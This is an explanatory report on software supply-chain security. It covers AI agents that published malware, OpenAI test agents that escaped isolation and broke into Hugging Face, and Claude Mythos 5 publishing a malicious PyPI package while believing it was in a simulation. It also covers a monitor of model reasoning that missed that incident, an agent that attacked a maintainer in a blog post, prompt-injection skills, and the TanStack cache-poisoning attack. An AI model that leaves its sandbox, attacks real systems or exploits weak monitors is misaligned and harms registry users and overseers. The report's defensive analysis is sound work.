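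In the discussions that Nguyen, Le and Babar studied, software problems usually had a concrete solution, such as an update or a safer setting. Problems with models and data often had none, and the fixes developers did suggest were frequently indirect.

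## AI agents as publishers, intruders and a burden on maintainers

In most of the attacks described so far, people wrote the malware, chose the names and uploaded the files. AI agents can now do this work. In 2026, some agents attacked a registry or its users during tests at AI companies, although nobody had intended them to. Other agents search open-source software for security flaws and send maintainers more reports than many can handle.

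### An agent that published malware

An AI agent probably created the fake Llama model that appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog, a software security company, traced the model to ARTEX, an agent for attacking computer systems that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog had high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the malware, but could not identify the person directing it.

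Fourteen seconds after the agent uploaded the credential stealer, the program ran on the machine where it was created and posted what it found to Hugging Face. This exposed the operator's OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list, which showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

The account then uploaded nine test repositories. Five hours after the fake Llama model, it published another malicious model under a new account name. This one contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

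Uploading malware in bulk was already easy, as the ClawHavoc campaign had shown. An agent also makes it easier to revise an attack, because it can test a malicious model, see how the hub responds and publish a different one the same day. An operator could use the same method to register look-alike names, or the package names that coding models invent.

Nobody knows how many malicious uploads come from agents. JFrog could identify this one only because of its mistake, and a more careful operator's uploads might look like a person's. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found criminals using ARTEX elsewhere to steal passwords and the certificates developers use to prove a program is theirs.

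### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, with no criminal directing them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but on 8 July they reached the internet and began searching Hugging Face for material to help them with the test.

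OpenAI's technical report describes what they accessed between 10 and 13 July:

- They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face.
- They gained administrator-level access to some of its internal systems and obtained working credentials.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They read some private data and copied part of it to public repositories.

The agents also submitted a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but nobody merged or released it. This was the closest the intrusion came to an attack like the one on keyv, in which a malicious change to the source code reached users.

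Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company also checked its published packages and found them clean. It published these findings on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible and while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI later reported that agents had used public dataset repositories to store files, so Hugging Face's finding probably means the agents had not corrupted material other people relied on.

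AI agents that were trying to pass a test might have been able to replace other users' models on Hugging Face. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access, which is usually enough to replace an account's models. The agents' narrow goal of passing the test may have limited the damage.

The test gave the agents a reason to look for outside help, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, according to OpenAI. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents also attempted a supply-chain attack inside OpenAI by storing their own software under the name of a trusted test program. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the software.

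Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It tightened the rules on what can run on its internal systems and now alerts staff to serious signals within minutes, any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the research model. It has since restricted network access from its research systems and now requires high-risk model code to run in separate virtual machines. It also expanded its use of automated monitors that read models' written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert.

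OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had let the tests continue after an alert on 27 June. After another on 5 July, they shut down a compromised internal service, then resumed the tests two days later.

### A malicious package from a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The incident that worried Anthropic most involved PyPI. Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. The model opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 real systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The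 package was reportedly available for about an hour, according to AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*.

PyPI's registration checks didn't stop an AI agent from publishing a package. The package was installed 15 times, which is a lot for an unknown package from a new account, though some of those installations may have come from security scanners that install new uploads automatically.

Anthropic judged that the model had acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger signs, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They found no attempt to hide its actions and no goal beyond the exercise.

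In a simulated repeat of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour, secured its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards.

It also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incident. Those that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed it, because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. OpenAI's plan also relies partly on monitors that read reasoning, which could have the same weakness.

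Both companies had removed safeguards that their public products have, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a malicious package does a registry the same harm whether a criminal or a model under test uploaded it.

### More flaws than fixes

AI models have quickly become better at finding security flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

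In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to search important software for flaws. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of those it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities. Of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. The rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

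The 217 understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, because it counts every fix that maintainers released after a report, even if they never replied. Using the dashboard for both dates, with the May figures from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives a fairer picture of the trend:

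| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Projects | Patched | Still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 6.6 reports for every flaw they patched.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the ledger, which gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes between September and November. That comparison is partly unfair, because many of the reports were new. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports 2,096 flaws waiting for a fix in September, so more than half of the 4,866 waiting in November had entered the ledger in the previous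 eight weeks. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes.

Duplicates are a clearer warning sign, having risen from two to more than 1,600 over the same period. VulnCheck attributes this to delay, since the longer the delay, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. As more companies scan the same popular projects, a maintainer may have to read several reports of one flaw.

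The quality of the reports is disputed. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, according to Anthropic (2026). But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for all findings. In an analysis cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

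### What happened at curl

curl is a tool and library for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had written 53% of its recorded changes by January 2026 (Stenberg (2026), in *My first 20,000 curl commits*). In 2025 he complained publicly about "AI slop", meaning long, confident reports of flaws that didn't exist. He estimated that July that about a fifth of the year's submissions were slop and only about 5% had described a real vulnerability.

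curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send bad ones. It also moved reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub but reversed that in March, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls the move a mistake. The payments did not return.

The reports then improved in quality but increased in number. In October, curl prepared a release that fixed one high-severity flaw and 21 less serious ones (Stenberg, 2026). It had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021. From 26 October, curl required people to submit low- and medium-severity reports as public GitHub issues. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this as a way to survive the "avalanche" of reports. In recent years, over 90% of reported flaws had been rated below high severity. Attackers can read the public reports, but so can outsiders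 whom Stenberg has asked to assess reports and propose fixes.

By early November Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 of those, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. So about one in four of the assessed reports described a real vulnerability, far below the outside firms' 94.2%. Part of the gap arises because those firms also count real bugs that a maintainer has no reason to fix. curl is also unusually well tested, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left to find than most projects.

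Other bounty programmes have cut back. *Security Research Ops*, a web page self-published by the security researcher theluckystrike, reports that HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software, because AI-assisted reports were arriving faster than maintainers could fix the flaws.

Code contributions create similar work, because a maintainer has to review each one. In January 2026 the developers of the drawing library tldraw announced that they would automatically close code changes from outsiders, after receiving many poor ones written with AI. The next month, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

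### Agents that write patches and check code

Agents can take on some of this work. In August 2025 seven automated systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The models behind these systems are now more than a year old, so current agents can probably do better.

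Some services that find security flaws now also supply patches. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Anthropic's free scanning service sends maintainers proposed fixes with its reports. The security company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw (VulnCheck).

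Checking a report carefully before sending it may help as much as a patch. Cornelißen's small AI-assisted project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, after confirming each one and preparing evidence that the maintainer could reproduce. Maintainers fixed 80% of them. The project sent about eight reports per recipient, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so sending fewer reports to each recipient doesn't explain its higher fix rate. However, this is one team's account of its own work, and the recipient projects may have been easier to fix or more willing to help.

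Agents also help defenders investigate attacks and examine uploads, as Koi did with agents in its audit of ClawHub. Hugging Face used agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the July intrusion, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models' safeguards had blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

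There is less evidence on whether agents save maintainers time overall. In early 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and found that AI tools made them 19% slower. This result is a poor guide to 2026 because coding agents have improved so much since then, and the study measured programming rather than sorting through security reports.

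### The load on a one-person project

The hours a maintainer spends on security reports depend on how many reports arrive, how many are correct and who writes the fixes. Suppose that assessing a report takes one hour, writing a fix takes four, and checking a fix that someone else wrote takes one. These times are illustrative. The table shows the total hours needed to deal with six real flaws:

| | About one report in four is correct, as at curl | 94% of reports are correct |
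|---|---|---|
| Maintainer writes each fix | 49 hours | 30 hours |
| Each report includes a good fix | 31 hours | 12 hours |

Checked reports with good fixes would cut the work per real flaw by about three-quarters. Total work would still rise if AI tools found more than about four times as many real flaws. An incorrect fix would add work, because the maintainer would have to discover the error and then write a correct fix.

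Maintainers' workload has probably risen on the projects that AI companies scan. Nobody has published a count of maintainers' hours before and after the scans, but curl has changed its rules to cope, and the number of unpatched reports has grown quickly. Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* that maintainers are receiving more security findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. This may increase the pressure, since a volunteer on holiday could miss much of that period.

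This programme has probably changed little for most one-person projects, because Anthropic has sent reports to only 680 projects, while npm alone has millions of packages. But companies tend to scan widely used projects first, and a takeover of one of those would do the most damage.

Extra work for maintainers also makes a takeover like the one at xz easier. An agent could now write both the useful patches and the complaints about slow updates, and keep this up for years at little cost. A maintainer with dozens of unanswered reports has good reason to accept a stranger's help and little time to check who the stranger is.

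## Controls on who can publish

Since 2022, registries have added checks at most of the steps between a maintainer's login and a user's download. A registry can use these to verify that a release comes from an account or build system that the maintainers authorised, but it can't tell whether a stranger who offers to help a tired maintainer is honest.

### Second factors

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, usually a six-digit code from a phone app. The app and the registry share a secret, and both combine it with the current time to compute the same code, which changes every 30 seconds. A thief who finds the password in an old leak can't log in without the phone.

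npm began requiring a second factor in February 2022, from maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents. It extended the rule to 500 packages in May and, in November, to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. RubyGems set its threshold at 180 million total downloads that August. PyPI started with the most downloaded 1% of its projects and has required a second factor from every account since January 2024. npm moved more cautiously. It made two-factor publishing the default for new packages in December 2025 but left the settings of existing ones alone, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

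The phone app for two-factor authentication is free and takes minutes to set up, but some volunteers resented having a new requirement added to their unpaid work. In July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites, a small Python package that PyPI had classed as critical, deleted it and uploaded it again to remove the label. The deletion also removed old versions that other projects needed.

Two-factor codes can also be phished, because a code works for whoever enters it first. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a fake npm site that collects the password and code, then sends the victim to npm's real sign-in page, as if the login had failed. Josh Junon's account had a second factor when he responded to a phishing email in September 2025, and his packages were far above npm's threshold for requiring one.

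### Keys that don't work on fake sites

WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with a cryptographic key, closes this gap. When a maintainer registers, her phone, laptop or USB security key creates a pair of keys and gives the registry the public one. At each login, the registry sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it is on, and the device signs both with the private key. npmjs.com rejects a signature made for npmjs.help, even if the fake page fooled the maintainer. This would very probably have stopped the attack on Junon. It would have protected the axios maintainer less, because the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer.

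npm stopped accepting new code-app registrations in autumn 2025 and plans to phase out the existing ones (GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025)). At PyPI, just over half of active users had a phishing-resistant factor by the end of that year, according to its annual review.

Most recent phones and laptops can hold such a key at no extra cost. A separate security key costs a few tens of dollars, and a careful maintainer needs a spare. Anyone who loses both has to use a recovery code, which an attacker can steal. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone uses a recovery code or changes the email address, which gives the real owner time to object (GitHub). It extended the recovery-code rule to all accounts in September.

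### Short-lived tokens

An automated build system can't touch a security key, so maintainers give it a token, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who has a copy of the token can use it. The first Shai-Hulud worm spread by collecting tokens, and later that month GitHub promised in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) to limit their lifetime to seven days. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) describes one of the steps that followed.

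| Date | Change at npm |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | New tokens that can publish last seven days by default and 90 at most; before, the default was 30 days and there was no maximum |
| 5 November 2025 | npm stops issuing "classic" tokens, which gave broad access to an account; new publishing tokens require a second factor unless the maintainer turns this off for automation |
| 9 December 2025 | npm cancels all classic tokens, three weeks later than planned; a login now lasts two hours |
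| August 2026 (planned date) | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer change passwords, maintainers or publishing settings |
| About January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer publish directly |

The controls in place so far are weaker than those planned. Maintainers can still choose a 90-day token lifetime, and anyone who steals a token that bypasses two-factor authentication can publish with it until about January 2027, roughly 16 months after the Shai-Hulud attack.

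Expiry dates on tokens and keys work best against attackers who are slow to use what they steal. A worm uses a stolen token within minutes, so a limit of seven or 90 days does little to stop it. But the key that let an attacker into LiteLLM's systems in October 2026 had been exposed for 136 days, and a 90-day limit on keys of that kind would have made it useless by then.

Volunteers have to replace a 90-day token about four times a year in every build system that uses it. *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing* reports that the change has gone badly because tokens expire at inconvenient times.

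In September 2026 npm added a token that can submit a release for approval but can't publish it. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that the token can still do other things, including move the labels that mark a version as the latest. Someone who stole the token could therefore point new users to an old version with a known flaw without uploading anything.

### Trusted publishing

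Trusted publishing removes the stored token altogether. On npm it works like this:

1. The maintainer tells npm which code repository may publish the package, and which file there defines the release workflow, the automated steps that build and upload it.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues an identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the branch, and signs it.
3. npm checks GitHub's signature, compares the details with the maintainer's settings and accepts the upload.
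4. The token expires shortly afterwards.

Trusted publishing lets a project's build service release packages with short-lived credentials, so there is no publishing token on a maintainer's laptop for malware to steal. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, RubyGems followed that December, and npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, added it in July 2025. LiteLLM still had a permanent PyPI credential in March 2026, nearly three years after PyPI began offering trusted publishing.

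npm checks that an approved workflow ran, but not who started it or what code it contained. On 1 June 2026, attackers put backdoors in Red Hat's npm packages by using a maintainer's GitHub account to add a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that npm accepted the releases because a workflow with the approved filename could publish from any branch. Red Hat's protections on the main branch didn't prevent the attack because the attackers didn't change that branch.

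An npm package could stay linked to a GitHub repository whose owner had given up their account name, and whoever claimed that name could then publish the package. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that more than 1,500 packages were exposed. GitHub's fix makes links it has not validated expire after 48 hours (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). PyPI had guarded against this by recording the GitHub owner's permanent numeric ID as well as the name.

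Since September 2026 a package can have several approved workflows, and npm accepts a release that matches any one of them (GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026)). Maintainers can therefore discard the last tokens they had kept for unusual releases, but an attacker can target whichever workflow is least protected.

According to PyPI's annual review, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. These projects made up roughly 7% of the registry but over 20% of the year's uploads, so active projects had adopted it more than dormant ones. GitHub's announcements of its changes to npm give no comparable figure.

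The method is free for public projects on GitHub, and after the initial set-up, maintainers don't have to renew tokens. However, they can't use it for a package's first release on npm, and it works only with build services the registry supports.

### Approval before release

npm has offered "staged publishing" since May 2026. A workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor (GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026)). Any type of token can add to the queue, as InfoQ (2026) explains, because the proof that a person is present comes at approval. The approver can download the package and inspect it first. Since September she also has to wait for npm's malware scan to finish.

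Approval shows that someone with a maintainer's second factor agreed to the release. npm lets the same person prepare and approve a release. This is sensible for the many packages with a single maintainer, who otherwise couldn't publish, but it means that staging protects better against stolen tokens than against a dishonest maintainer such as Jia Tan, who could have approved his own backdoored release of xz under the same rule.

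Projects with several maintainers can require two people to approve a release. LiteLLM had such a rule in October 2026, but the attacker satisfied it with two stolen tokens. npm's approval step is harder to fake because a token alone can't complete it. It still depends on the approver noticing something wrong, and someone who approves a release every few days will probably check little beyond the version number.

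When releases are staged, an urgent security fix has to wait until a volunteer maintainer has her phone or key to hand. Staging is optional, but a newly added trusted workflow can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows it to publish directly.

### Provenance, and the release that lacked it

A provenance attestation lets outsiders check which source and build process produced a package. On npm, the build service presents its identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service, which issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The build then signs a statement naming the repository, workflow and file hash, and a public log records the signature. About 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included an attestation, according to PyPI's annual review. Trusted publishing automates the process, so it adds almost no work for the maintainer.

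An attestation that names a package's source repository is useful against impostors. The developer who published `postmark-mcp` could not have produced one that named Postmark's own repository. But a user benefits only if some program checks the attestation against the expected repository.

Genuine axios releases in the main version line carried attestations, but the malicious 1.14.1, which the attacker published directly from the stolen account, had none. npm still accepted it, and users' installers fetched it. npm's signature-checking command, `npm audit signatures`, reports invalid attestations but doesn't treat a missing one as an error. Most packages have never had an attestation, so a rule requiring one for every package would reject most of the registry.

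A narrower rule would have worked, under which an installer can reject a newer release that lacks an attestation if the package's earlier releases regularly carried them. The alternative installer pnpm had offered this as an optional setting since November 2025. The rule would sometimes block an honest maintainer who published from a laptop because the build service was down, but that is a small drawback for packages with hundreds of millions of downloads.

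The attacker who released malware through axios bypassed the approved workflow, which left a difference that a program could have detected before anyone installed the package. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about JavaScript development, argues that provenance would not have helped, because the attacker controlled the maintainer's session and could have used the approved workflow. That is a fair objection to relying on provenance alone.

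### TanStack

The opposite case came six weeks later. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages, all with valid attestations, without stealing a password or a stored token. TanStack's *Postmortem*, by its founder Tanner Linsley, reconstructs the attack:

1. The attacker copied TanStack's public repository and proposed a change to it. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built proposed changes to measure their effect on file size. Its trigger, `pull_request_target`, ran the attacker's code inside the main repository's environment, with no approval from a maintainer.
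2. That code put a tampered set of packages into a shared cache, which saves later builds from downloading everything again. It filed them under the exact name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposed change and closed it.
3. Almost eight hours after that, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cache, and the attacker's code read the trusted-publishing identity token from the build machine's memory.
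4. The code used that token to publish straight to npm, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

The malware was a worm that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and server login keys (OSV, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx*, 2026). It spread from TanStack to other publishers' packages, including Mistral's official library. The attack also led to a ransom incident at the monitoring software company Grafana Labs. The company reports that outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

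TanStack's developers had given the file-size job read-only permissions to keep untrusted code away from the release process, but those permissions don't restrict writes to the cache.

Luck shortened the attack, because the malicious code broke the project's tests. The workflow therefore skipped its own publishing step and ended in failure, and the releases looked odd. TanStack had no alarm of its own, but an outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50, half an hour after the first release. The maintainers couldn't withdraw most of the versions because npm doesn't allow this once other packages depend on them. The malware stayed installable until npm's staff removed it.

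According to the organisation behind SLSA, a widely used set of standards for secure builds, npm's provenance corresponds to Level 2 (SLSA, 2026), though several reports described the malicious packages as meeting Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't alter another's cache and that code inside a build can't reach the signing credentials. TanStack's build met neither of these additional requirements. The organisation has an interest in defending its own standard, but the attack clearly depended on the shared cache, so separate caches would have blocked it.

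The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who required all three would still have accepted the malware. Two other checks might have caught it. SLSA points out that both publishing runs had ended in failure, and an alert for packages published from failed runs would have gone off within minutes. An independent party could also have rebuilt the packages from the public source and found that they didn't match the published ones.

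Staged publishing became generally available on npm 11 days after the attack. If TanStack had allowed its workflow only to stage releases, npm would have refused the attacker's direct uploads. The attacker could have staged the 84 versions instead, but a maintainer would have found them waiting after a failed release.

TanStack has since removed the risky trigger, set its workflows to use exact tool versions and required phishing-resistant login. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack also considered restricting who may propose changes, which would have meant losing help from strangers. In June 2026, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from writing to the shared cache, which closed part of the attack route for everyone.

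Red Hat's attestations recorded the temporary branches the attackers had used, a clue that TanStack's lacked, but Proulx notes that nobody checked. At least five separate attacks on npm between May and September 2026 produced malicious releases with valid attestations: TanStack, Red Hat, keyv, OpenAPI React Query Codegen and GHAPPIER. A valid signature shows where a package came from, but not that the code is safe. The axios case shows that even this limited information protects users only if a program acts on it.

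### Whether the mandates reduced takeovers

No published comparison isolates the effect of any of these controls on account takeovers. The available figures measure compliance. For example, GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication for code contributors in 2023, and nearly 95% of those who received the requirement that year complied.

Comparing packages just below and just above npm's thresholds would test a mandate better than counting attacks before and after it, because attackers became more active and registries changed several rules at once. Packages with 450 dependents are much like packages with 550, but the 2022 rule covered only the second group, so a difference in takeovers between them would be good evidence of the rule's effect. Takeovers may be too rare for the comparison to show anything.

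The cases suggest that attackers adapted. Junon's attacker phished a second factor in 2025. The Shai-Hulud worms collected tokens, which let them publish without a second factor. In 2026, several attackers went through the build process, where there may be no stored token to steal. Each of these attacks takes more skill than trying a leaked password, so the controls have probably kept out some less capable attackers. The controls have also made GitHub accounts and workflows more valuable targets.

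### Hugging Face, the MCP registry and ClawHub

The AI registries check less, and their rules change often. The table gives the most recent well-documented rules, from 2025 for Hugging Face and early 2026 for ClawHub.

| | Hugging Face | Official MCP registry | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Free account, second factor optional | GitHub login or proof of control over a web domain | GitHub login |
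| Ownership check for names | None for ordinary accounts; optional badge for verified organisations | Name must match the GitHub account or domain | None that stopped look-alike skill names |
| Minimum account age | None | None | More than a week |
| Signatures | Optional for individual changes | Not required | Not required |

The MCP registry's ownership check is the strictest of the three. A publisher who wants a name beginning `io.github.alice` has to log in to GitHub as alice. To use a company's domain in a name, a publisher has to add a DNS record for the domain or a file to its website. If the entry points to a package on npm or PyPI, the package must contain the server's registry name, which shows that the same publisher controls both. These checks don't stop an impostor from publishing `postmark-mcp` under their own account, because the registry checks ownership of only the first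 part of the name.

ClawHub's account-age rule is a weak barrier to planned attacks. Whoever ran the ClawHavoc campaign needed about 12 accounts and could have prepared them all in the same week. A waiting period is more useful against improvised attacks. A one-week wait would probably have lasted longer than the test in which Claude Mythos 5 published malware from a new PyPI account.

The MCP registry and ClawHub rely largely on GitHub's login. This saves volunteers from managing another password and gives the registries GitHub's protections, but anyone who steals a GitHub account also gains control of the owner's tools.

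**Signed models.** In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A user's program can then recompute the hashes to detect any change to the weights, settings or chat template. Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025. Hugging Face doesn't require signatures, and the usual loading libraries don't check for them.

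Signing would help most when an attacker steals an upload token for a well-known account, provided the signing key is stored elsewhere. It would help much less with quantised models, because the original developer's signature doesn't match the altered weights and the converter has to sign the new files. That signature identifies the converter but doesn't show that the conversion was faithful. For example, Mir2k could have validly signed the poisoned models found in November 2026.

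Signatures may suit skills better. An agent could tie the user's approval to a signed version of the skill and ask again whenever the contents change.

### Anonymous and poorer contributors

Many good maintainers use pseudonyms, and most of the controls described here don't require a legal name. A second factor, for example, is meant to show that the same person has returned, which a pseudonymous maintainer can prove as easily as anyone else. Critics fear that stricter publishing rules will push out pseudonymous maintainers, as well as some who live where a security key costs several days' wages.

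Equipment and platforms are a more serious obstacle. In 2022, Google donated 4,000 security keys for maintainers of critical PyPI projects, but it could send them only to Japan and a few countries in Europe and North America. Maintainers elsewhere had to buy their own key or rely on a phone. npm's move away from apps that generate login codes will be hardest for people with old devices.

Trusted publishing favours large hosting companies. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens* quotes PyPI's policy that "a home-grown or personal use IdP will not be eligible", and asks how long it will be before everyone has to publish through Microsoft's GitHub. An IdP, or identity provider, is a service that confirms a build's identity. PyPI restricts which ones it accepts because anyone who broke into a badly run one could publish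 to the registry. npm maintainers can avoid relying on a large host by using staging tokens, which work from any build system, including a volunteer's own server, as long as a person approves the release.

Checking government identity documents would exclude far more people and might stop few serious attackers. The operators behind Jia Tan spent more than two years building a reputation, and a well-funded group like that could probably obtain false papers. Many of the other attackers used the real accounts of maintainers who would have passed any identity check. Document checks would make it harder to register fake accounts in bulk, but a waiting period and an upload limit for new accounts could have much of the same effect without requiring anyone's name.

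Signing can also threaten a developer's anonymity. When a person rather than a build service signs through Sigstore, the public log permanently records the email address used. To stay pseudonymous, a developer who signs a model needs a separate email address or a key that isn't linked to any address.

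## Scanning, delays and version pinning

Malicious releases still reach registries through authorised accounts and build systems, so registries also check uploads. Users can protect themselves further by pinning the versions they install, waiting before installing a new release and stopping packages from running code during installation.

### How registries screen uploads

Registries combine several kinds of screening:

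- **Known-malware matching** compares files with malware that someone has already identified. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses, collects verdicts from many companies' antivirus engines.
- **Code rules** search for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it.
- **Language-model review** asks a model to read the code and instructions and judge whether they fit the item's stated purpose.
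- **Sandbox runs** execute the item in an isolated environment and record the files it touches and the connections it opens.

The first two methods often miss skills whose harm lies in written instructions. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 78 known malicious skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal flagged 15, and ClawHub's own ClawScan flagged 29. Nineteen of the skills relied on prompt injection, meaning text that redirects the agent. VirusTotal flagged none of those, and ClawScan flagged three.

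The researchers' own tool, which starts with a language-model review, flagged all 78 skills and none of 22 harmless ones. The test set was small, though, and the results depended heavily on the model. Across four models run on the same collection of skills, the share judged vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%.

Their sandbox confirmed harmful behaviour in only six of the 78. It ran only skills that a marketplace scanner had also flagged. A sandbox can record only what happens during the test, so it may miss a skill that waits for a certain date or kind of user before doing harm.

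When a scanner or researcher reports malware, the registry can quarantine the item to stop new installations while staff investigate, and then delete or restore it. In March 2026, PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 73 minutes after the first report. Quarantining or deleting an item does not remove copies that people have already installed.

Skill hubs often only display a warning, which gives no protection if the agent ignores it. Hossain and colleagues installed a ClawHub skill called `update` that VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had both marked as suspicious. When they asked the agent for a routine version check, it tried to install an unrelated trading program but failed because it lacked administrator rights.

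### The ClawHub audit

Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners whose results ClawHub showed in June 2026: a language-model scanner, a static scanner that applies code rules, and VirusTotal. All three had given a usable verdict on 61,990 of the registry's 65,175 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38%. Almost every flag was "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The language-model scanner, for example, called 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

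To check which verdicts were right, two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled disagreements by discussion. They flagged 69 for raising a definite concern that warranted human review, for example about privacy or money. This category is broader than malicious skills. The researchers weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

| Scanner | Share of skills warranting review that it flagged (sensitivity) | Share of other skills that it passed (specificity) | Share of its flags that were right (precision) |
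|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
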